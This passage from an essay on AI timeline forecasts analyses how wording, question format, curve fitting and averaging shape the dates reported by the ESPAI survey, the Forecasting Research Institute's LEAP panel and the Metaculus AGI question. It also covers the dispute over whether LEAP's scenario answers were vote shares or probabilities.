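"Task" may suggest something short and self-contained, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, both on ESPAI's list of tasks. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with the unexpected and answering for mistakes. These count as tasks too, but a respondent might not think of them when reading "every task". If so, the HLMI group was imagining an easier achievement than the definition describes.

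Some respondents in the FAOL group may have imagined a harder milestone than the one described. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would justify a later date, but the instruction to ignore adoption rules out that reading. If specialists reviewing the surveys could read FAOL as requiring deployment, some respondents hurrying through a 15-minute questionnaire probably did too.

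AI Impacts could separate some of these explanations by letting a random half of the FAOL group skip the questions about particular occupations. If that half's date fell to about the HLMI date, those questions would be the main cause. If it stayed near 2100, the cause would more likely be the idea of an occupation or of full automation.

Until someone runs that test, there is no good reason to treat the HLMI date as what researchers really think and the FAOL date as an oddity. Other authors tend to do so anyway. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that many readers have seen only the earlier date.

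### Naming the years or the probabilities

AI Impacts also randomly assigns each respondent either fixed-probabilities or fixed-years questions for the whole survey. In principle the format shouldn't matter, because someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in either one.

In 2023, however, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

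The fixed-years group also gave later dates in the earlier rounds. For 2016, a regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* implies that fixed-probabilities respondents expected the wait for HLMI to be about 29% shorter, controlling for region, seniority and similar factors. If the format made no difference, a result at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. For 2022, Grace and colleagues report a difference in the same direction but don't give its size. The 29% comes from individual answers and the 2023 figures come from aggregate curves, so comparing them doesn't show that the effect has grown.

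The median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates, show the inconsistency more directly:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was only 30%. (The last row has two different periods because an early version of the survey had 40 years in the HLMI question by mistake, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

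The same thing happens with more ordinary forecasts. In the fixed-years group, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of researchers named that year or an earlier one for a 50% chance, so the first group's median forecast would have been unusually late in the second.

Dreksler and colleagues suggested that the formats disagreed in their survey on AI experience because people asked for a year could not say "never". That can't be the main reason here, since ESPAI respondents could type "never" and a few did. People may also take the numbers in a question as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that the interesting part of the forecast lies in that range and spread their probabilities across it. Someone who has to name a year for 90% must become nearly certain at some point,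 and may choose an earlier year than if they considered years one by one.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites earlier research that found similar differences between formats but offers "no clear guidance" on which gives more accurate forecasts. The team therefore weights the two formats equally. This is reasonable when neither is known to be better, but there is no particular reason to think a date halfway between two inconsistent answers is right. In AI Impacts' FAQ on its methods, Grace lists inconsistency between question versions among the survey's most serious limitations.

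The question format affects comparisons between rounds less, because AI Impacts uses the same two formats every time. Even the longer of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' forecasts moved earlier than it is for any particular date.

### Asking about shares of tasks

In their 2018 survey of conference attendees, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks, rather than all of them, at least as well as a typical human. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. They distinguished tasks from jobs for their respondents, since AI might be able to do half of what a lawyer does, for example, without being able to replace the lawyer.

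They also distinguished between many narrow AI systems that could do these tasks collectively and one broadly capable system that could do them all. From the 164 people who completed the survey, they got these waits for a 50% chance, counted from 2018:

| Share of paid tasks | Many narrow systems | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 years (2030) | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 33 years (2051) |
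| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 56 years (2074) |

For narrow systems, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubles the predicted wait. A date for "human-level AI" could therefore move by 25 years depending on which share of paid work the speaker means. Requiring a single system instead of many changes the date by only six to eight years.

These answers also cast some doubt on how people read the HLMI question. In 2016, ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Two years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave 50 years for machines to do 99% of tasks only as well as a typical human, at any cost. The second group gave a slightly longer wait for an easier target, even though it included people from a conference on human-level AI, who tended to give early dates. Perhaps seeing percentages led them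 to think about the last few tasks, which people are likely to overlook when they read "every task". The samples were different, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the HLMI date is too early for machines that fully meet the definition.

The 99% dates would be a little later if they included every respondent. Fifteen of the 164 gave answers of more than 5,000 years for 99% of tasks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated as "never" and left out of the calculation. Only five gave such answers for 50% of tasks.

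Respondents also estimated what share of tasks AI could do at fixed times. The medians were 21.5% in 2018, 40% five years later and 60% ten years later. Linear interpolation between the last two figures has AI reaching half of all tasks after seven and a half years, whereas the direct question gave about 12. This does not fit the ESPAI pattern neatly, because here the respondents who named a percentage for each year gave the faster forecast. They were also estimating a share of tasks, not a probability. The two are easy to confuse, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that a LEAP report confuses shares of panelists with probabilities.

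### Turning three answers into a curve

An ESPAI respondent gives only three points, each a year paired with a probability. The two question formats produce different points, so analysts can't average them directly. To estimate each respondent's probability for a year such as 2035 or 2060, they have to fit a curve to that person's points.

AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a common way to describe how long people will wait for an event. Its density at time *t* is

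f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where *k* controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a shorter or longer period, and Γ(k) is a constant that helps make the total probability 1. The area under this curve up to time *t*, written F(t), is the chance that the event has happened by then. If *k* is 1, the event is equally likely to arrive in each year that it hasn't arrived already. If *k* is greater than 1, the yearly chance starts low and rises.

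Each person's curve uses the values of *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the person's three probabilities and the curve's probabilities at the same points. The aggregate forecast for any year is the mean of F(t) across all respondents.

Curve fitting matters most for respondents who never gave a probability near 50%. In the fixed-years format, half of the people asked about FAOL gave it a chance of 10% or less within 50 years, the longest period on the form. A gamma curve with *k* = 2 and θ = 94 years closely fits the three median answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, and it reaches 50% after about 158 years. Those answers cover only the first 50 years, so the remaining century or so comes from the shape of the gamma distribution, which also assumes that the event is certain to happen eventually.

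The curve may not match a person's answers even within the range they cover. A gamma distribution has two adjustable values, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that when the curve can't fit all three, it often fits two well and the third very poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

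Adamczewski blames the use of squared differences. A curve that gives 99.98% where the person said 90% is off by about 10 percentage points, the same as a curve that gives 60% where the person said 50%, although the first changes the person's opinion far more. A better measure is log loss, which adds up −[p log q + (1−p) log(1−q)] over the three points, where *p* is the person's probability and *q* is the curve's. Log loss heavily penalises a curve that gives a probability near 0% or 100% when the person did not.

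Adamczewski tried log loss and several other families of curves, including the Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, but preferred "flexible" curves that pass through all three points exactly. These changes made hardly any difference to the aggregate forecast. Squared differences gave very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, but most fits were acceptable. In the examples with the worst errors, the curve missed the 10% or 90% point rather than the 50% point. Adamczewski admits not fully understanding why the effect is so small. The finding is more convincing because the flexible curves come from Adamczewski's own forecasting software, so Adamczewski had some reason to hope they would matter.

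### Mean and median curves

The choice of average makes a bigger difference. Suppose three researchers give these chances of HLMI:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Second researcher | 15% | 45% | 80% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Median | 15% | 45% | 75% |
| Mean | 15% | 32% | 53% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example connects each person's points with straight lines instead of fitting gamma curves. The median curve shows the middle researcher's probability at each year. Just after year 20 this is the second researcher, whose probability rises from 45% by 1.75 points a year and reaches 50% at about 23 years. The mean curve rises from 32.3% at 20 years to 53.3% at 40, or 1.05 points a year, and reaches 50% at about 37 years.

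Without the sceptic, both curves would reach 50% at about 22 years. Adding the sceptic delays the median by one year and the mean by 15. Each person's forecast has a third of the weight in the mean, so while the sceptic stays close to zero, the other two have to average almost 75% before the mean reaches 50%, which takes until year 37. The median is the same however far the sceptic is below the other two.

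A sceptic who gave HLMI no chance at all would delay the mean by only another year or so, whereas a single answer can shift an average of dates by any amount. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, which probably explains the mean wait of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. Roughly 390 people answered that question in the fixed-probabilities format, so three answers of "never" would add about 775,000 years to the mean.

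The mean curve is useful for someone who doesn't know which expert to believe. It gives the probability they would assign, on average, if they adopted the forecast of a randomly chosen respondent. It also weights minority opinions by how many respondents hold them. If a tenth of researchers are sure that HLMI will arrive within five years and the rest are sure that it won't, the mean is 10% and the median is zero. A government deciding whether to prepare would want to know about the 10%.

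The median curve better describes a typical respondent. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so a few people who misunderstood the question or exaggerated can't move it far. But it can change abruptly when opinion is split. If two more sceptics with the same views joined the three researchers in the example, the median chance within 40 years would drop from 75% to 5%, while the mean would drop from 53% to 34%.

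Opinion about FAOL is split in this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The FAOL date of 2116 is therefore roughly the point at which respondents who are nearly sure it will have happened balance those who are nearly sure it won't have. It doesn't reflect a common belief that the odds are even by then. HLMI answers also vary widely, but they don't form two such separate clusters.

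Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme predictions more weight. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, while this method gives 3.2%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5.1%, but the geometric method's result falls to 1.0%. This makes sense if the person who said 0.1% had a good reason for choosing it over 1%. In ESPAI, though, many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% forces the result to zero. Analysts can replace such answers with less extreme ones, but then the result depends heavily on the replacement.

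### Adamczewski's combined forecast

In the reanalysis, which AI Impacts (2024) published in December, Adamczewski used the median and the flexible curves. The more radical step was to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, into one forecast for the automation of "all tasks or occupations". The results for the 2023 survey were:

| Forecast | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
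| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast is 26 years later than the usual HLMI date at the 50% point, but seven years earlier at the 80% point. Combining the questions can't have caused the second difference, because a combined forecast using the mean would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843. The earlier date comes from using the median, which isn't delayed by the minority who give low probabilities even centuries ahead. As a result, the combined curve rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL under the published method.

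Using the median makes researchers look more certain as a group than using the mean does, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the switch is an improvement. The main advantage is convenience, because the median gives the same curve whether analysts take the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. A reader could reasonably keep the mean and accept the other recommendations.

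Adamczewski is moderately confident that the two questions should be combined. The argument is that most people will remember only one date, so publishing two lets them pick whichever suits them. AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so it can't object on principle to combining different wordings.

However, the formats ask about the same event, while respondents may see HLMI and FAOL as different events, in which case 2073 is a forecast of neither. Weighting HLMI and FAOL equally was also a choice, and weighting them by the number of people who answered would have moved the date toward HLMI. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but the 2024 results still include separate dates. Publishing both dates and always quoting them together would address selective quotation without hiding the size of the wording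 effect.

Adamczewski is most confident that graphs should show how much respondents disagree. Earlier graphs had a narrow band around the aggregate curve to show how precisely the survey had measured the average, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph, so Adamczewski shades the middle half of the curves instead. That band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

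Some of that spread comes from the wording, because the band includes people who answered different questions in different formats. Adamczewski acknowledges that it may be more accurate to call expert opinion unstable than divided. But researchers still disagree when they all answer the same question. In 2023, among those who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 2030 to 2073.

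## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to address two problems with ESPAI. ESPAI mostly surveys new people each time, which makes it hard to tell whether researchers have changed their minds, and it pays participants the same however accurate their forecasts are. LEAP surveys the same people roughly once a month for at least three years, requires them to explain their forecasts in writing, and offers prizes for accuracy.

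### Recruiting and paying the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how they looked for the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. In the first three surveys, 339 of these experts completed at least one:

- Policy (119): research staff at think tanks and other institutions that work on AI.
- Computer science (76): highly cited AI authors of various ages, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences.
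- Industry (76): people who had helped to build the most advanced models or who worked for heavily funded AI companies.
- Economics (68): highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of US economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI.

The team also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others, which added 172 names. Only 22% of the experts are in the computer science group, whereas nearly everyone in ESPAI has published at an AI venue. The team weights the four groups equally so that the large policy group doesn't dominate the results.

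Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. The team also surveys about 1,400 members of the public, recruited mostly from people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. It weights their answers to match the US population, but can't correct for their being more willing than most people to work through surveys.

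Of the 4,013 people on the expert lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The other 59 experts probably came through recommendations and the *Time* lists. The 7% response rate is lower than ESPAI's, but experts were signing up for years of work with LEAP, compared with 15 minutes for ESPAI.

Murphy and colleagues compared the people who joined with those they had invited. Among participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of participants and 18% of invitees. After the team reweighted the answers, people with ties to effective altruism made up 12% and lab staff 16%, and the main results barely changed.

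That is a better correction than most surveys attempt, but it assumes that the lab employees who joined think like those who didn't. If those who joined are more sceptical than most lab employees, doubling their weight also doubles the influence of their scepticism.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters receive $1,000. In the early surveys, which had five or six questions each, the median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster spent 90. The experts' written explanations averaged 92 words. Human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations.

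The accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One common rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, they expect 0.30. The prizes can only encourage honesty on questions that are resolved while someone is still scoring the forecasts, so they do little to encourage it on a question about 2050.

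The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports 231 experts in the February 2026 wave. The experts who leave may well be those who find AI forecasting least interesting, so the panel could become less typical of experts over time.

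### The same people nine months later

Sarma and colleagues suggest that a fixed panel could help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025, about how large an impact AI will have had on society by 2040.

Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level that this implied. For people who answered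 both times, the results were:

| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of these experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the eighth.

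Some panelists changed their answers much more than the averages did, in both directions. 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If these percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people raised their answers by that much and 29 lowered them. Surveying two separate samples could have shown the small average rise, but not that a quarter of the people had moved at least five times as far as the average expert did.

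Those large moves are weak evidence of a trend by themselves. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 29 would happen more than one time in five. Some of the movement is probably noise, since few people can remember how they divided 100 points among ten levels nine months earlier. The averages, which rose for all three groups, are better evidence that opinion shifted.

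The superforecasters' change is harder to interpret. They moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half of the gap between the two groups. They may have responded more to the AI progress of those nine months. But panelists can also see each other's answers once the institute publishes the results, so some superforecasters may have moved toward the experts' view because they knew it. The institute could check this by giving the question to a group who had never seen the earlier answers.

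A panel also shows over time whose forecasts were accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI had already outpaced most panelists' near-term benchmark forecasts by the fourth wave. As more forecasts come due, the team plans to compare the long-range views of the most accurate panelists with everyone else's. That would be useful, though someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into the 2050s.

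### When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists

In the eighth wave, panelists also gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor.

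The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree on this before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

A footnote to the same announcement gives a different definition: the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that beat 90% of accountants but not the best ones could meet the main text's definition and fail the footnote's. Because the footnote has no cost limit, a system that cost 50 times as much as a person could meet only the footnote's definition. The main text is probably closer to what panelists read, since it describes the question in much more detail, but anyone quoting the 2050 date should say which definition they mean.

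Nor is 2050 an ordinary 50% year, because it assumes that the event happens before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives the overall chances:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62.5% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A 50% chance overall requires 62.5% on the conditional curve, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional curve is at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. If the superforecasters' curve rises at the same rate, their 50% year would be about 2054.

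The multiplication is correct for one person, but only approximate for a group, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

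The median of the first column of answers is 80% and the median of the second is 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 24%. With other answers, the true median could be higher than the product. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave, uses the same format. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that, if such an event happens by 2050, it happens by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance by 2035, though the second forecast could be misread as an overall chance of 50%.

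Even 2057 is surprisingly late compared with ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI. The LEAP question leaves out physical work, allows AI to fall short on a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost five times as much as a person, all of which should make the date earlier. On the other hand, the AI has to outperform professionals near the top of their field and has to be on sale. The question also mentions occupations, and ESPAI respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations. The panels differ too, so it's impossible to say how much of the 15-year difference comes from the question and how much from the respondents.

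The requirement that most panelists agree could also delay the date. Someone might expect a system to meet the definition in 2045 but think the panel will argue about it until 2048. Comparing AI with 2025 professionals does keep the standard from rising as human workers improve with AI's help. The institute has planned for at least three years of surveys, so somebody would have to keep the panel going or assemble another one to settle a question about 2050.

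### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP had already run into trouble by asking what a panel will conclude. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it is at least as good as any freelance software engineer, can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and can compress years of research into weeks or days.

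Panelists then estimated what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The first version of the white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 90% likely to win. A forum writer known as titotal then took up the argument and worked through the numbers.

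Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the panelist still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because experts disagree about how impressive AI is. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so 36% is also the answer most likely to win a prize. (If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.)

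We can also work backward from the published average. If a panelist expects a share *a* to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and a share *b* to choose it otherwise, then an answer of *s* implies a probability of (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). An answer of 23% could mean very different things:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
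|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Only the first row matches the original report, and it requires the whole panel to agree on the right answer.

Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that many people gave their own probabilities instead. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. If most people did the same, 23% may be close to the probability they had in mind, but nobody can tell from the answers whether they did.

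One of the report's authors at first defended describing the answers as probabilities. After a discussion with titotal, the institute changed the white paper and its announcement by early December 2025. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the wording gets useful information from stubborn people, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict how their colleagues will vote. He added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that this was only one of 18 questions, but said it was among the few about AI progress in general and the one many readers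 would care about most.

titotal's suggestion was to ask people directly for the probability of each scenario, then ask a second question about the panel's verdict that the institute can score. This seems clearly better. It takes an extra minute and would show how far the two answers differ.

The problem may have carried over into a related study. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper by Karger and colleagues, reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. But the study instructed respondents to consider how much experts might disagree about a given level of AI capability. This would be irrelevant if the question were only about what AI will be able to do, so these economists seem to have been predicting votes too. They had also seen the average LEAP answers, which may have influenced theirs.

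The AGI question from the eighth wave also depends on a panel vote, but it has less of this problem because it at least asks for a probability, namely that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer can still differ from the chance that AGI exists if panelists think the vote could be wrong. Someone might give AGI an 85% chance before 2100 and think the panel has a 95% chance of recognising it if it exists and a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it exists if it doesn't. They should answer 81.5%, which is close to their own view.

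### Whether the slow scenario is too fast

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. The slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, literature reviews as good as a capable doctoral student's, and songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Bouchard put the chance of all this by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000, and worried that calling it "slow" would lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would. This is an anchoring effect, in which people's estimates stay close to the starting point they are shown.

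A member of the report's team replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. Some panelists had complained that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. The team wanted to limit the number of scenarios, and other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes.

The reply addresses the logic of the question but not the anchoring. Someone who expects AI to stagnate can pick "slow", but someone unsure may assume that the middle scenario is what well-informed people expect. This could partly explain the 49% for moderate progress. Bouchard was right that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. To measure that, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a set of scenarios that started with no progress at all.

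However, Bouchard's own estimate for software has not held up well. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that one model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Completing half of eight-hour jobs no longer seems a remote prospect. The household robots are a better example of what might not arrive by 2030. When Bouchard checked in December 2025, forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032.

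### Forecasts that assume a scenario

In later waves, the institute has used the scenarios to ask about the effects of different rates of progress. The median expert in the ninth wave gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. A catastrophe here means an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 in 2023.

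These conditional forecasts let people who disagree about timelines compare their views on what AI would do. For example, two panelists might both expect rapid progress to bring longer lives, even if one thinks such progress is likely and the other thinks it is almost impossible.

Turning them into an overall forecast requires the probability of each scenario, which the first wave failed to measure. A 23% chance of rapid progress would add 2.3 percentage points to the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while a 4% chance would add 0.4.

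The difference between two conditional forecasts isn't necessarily the effect of AI either. If AI advances rapidly until 2030, the world has probably also avoided a major war or depression, so people might live somewhat longer even if AI did nothing for medicine.

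## Forecasting platforms and running lists of predictions

Metaculus updates its forecast as people post new answers, and companies, charities and bloggers maintain several lists of predictions. These sources offer more recent dates than ESPAI's and are easy to consult, but it can be hard to tell whose opinions they contain and what question those people were answering.

### The Metaculus question

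Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Forecasters don't stake money, so it isn't a prediction market, though people often call it one. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists other motives for taking part, including tournament prizes, accuracy leaderboards and wanting to be right.

Metaculus bases its community figure on the median forecast, giving recent forecasts more weight. Suppose five people chose 2060 last year and three chose 2030 this week. The ordinary median is 2060. If recent forecasts count double, 2030 has six-elevenths of the total weight and becomes the median. Metaculus excludes bots by default, and it hides the community figure for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts don't influence later ones.

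Its main AGI question, which opened in August 2020, asks when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, gives four conditions. A single system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose it
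- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam-style questions
- solve at least 90% of a benchmark's interview-level programming problems on the first try.

It also has to be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to report its progress while it builds the car.

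Because the system must meet all four conditions, AGI can't arrive on this definition before the hardest of them. That is probably the model car. In August 2026 a separate Metaculus question about a long, adversarial Turing test had a forecast of 2029, four years before the AGI date. (Only 180 people had answered that question, compared with 1,900 for AGI, so this is a rough guide.)

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI. It also argues that the definition is too lenient, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs or have new scientific ideas.

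The question could also resolve without a public test, through either a "confident credible statement" from the developers or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Forecasters therefore have to consider what companies will announce as well as what their systems can do.

### Why the Metaculus date moves

In 2020 the median was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it later moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a single year. By early 2025 it had fallen further, to April 2030, but it then rose to a later date than October 2031:

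| Date of reading | Forecasters | 25% year | 50% year | 75% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| About August 2025 | 1,741 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| Late October 2025 | about 1,800 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| February 2026 | about 1,800 | 2029 | 2033 | |
| March 2026 | about 1,800 | | September 2032 | |
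| August 2026 | 1,900 | | 2033 | |

The first two rows come from saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The third comes from the page for a related question by Anthony (2020), which also displays this forecast. The 2026 figures come from 80,000 Hours, a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, and Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, which the research firm AIMultiple updates regularly.

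The median rose from about five years away in early 2025 to more than seven and a half by late October. This is surprising because, from spring 2025, AI advanced faster than almost everyone had expected, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about something specific to this question, such as robots, but the median can also move without anyone changing their mind.

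Metaculus gives an example in which the community figure changes even though none of the three forecasters changes their opinion. Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community figure is 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins with 20%, and then to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

Between the first two readings in the table, 242 people joined the AGI question. They made up 14% of its forecasters by August, and probably had more than 14% of the influence because their answers were recent. If they tended to give late dates, they could account for part of the two-year rise. Metaculus could check this by plotting a second line for people who had forecasts on both dates.

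Changes to the criteria can have the same effect. Metaculus administrators sometimes clarify a question while it is open, although they try not to change its meaning, since that would be unfair to people who have already answered. If they made the robot task easier, the predicted date would probably move earlier even if nobody expected faster progress in AI. A forecaster who reads the conditions carefully for the first time, and notices the Ferrari requirement, might predict a later date.

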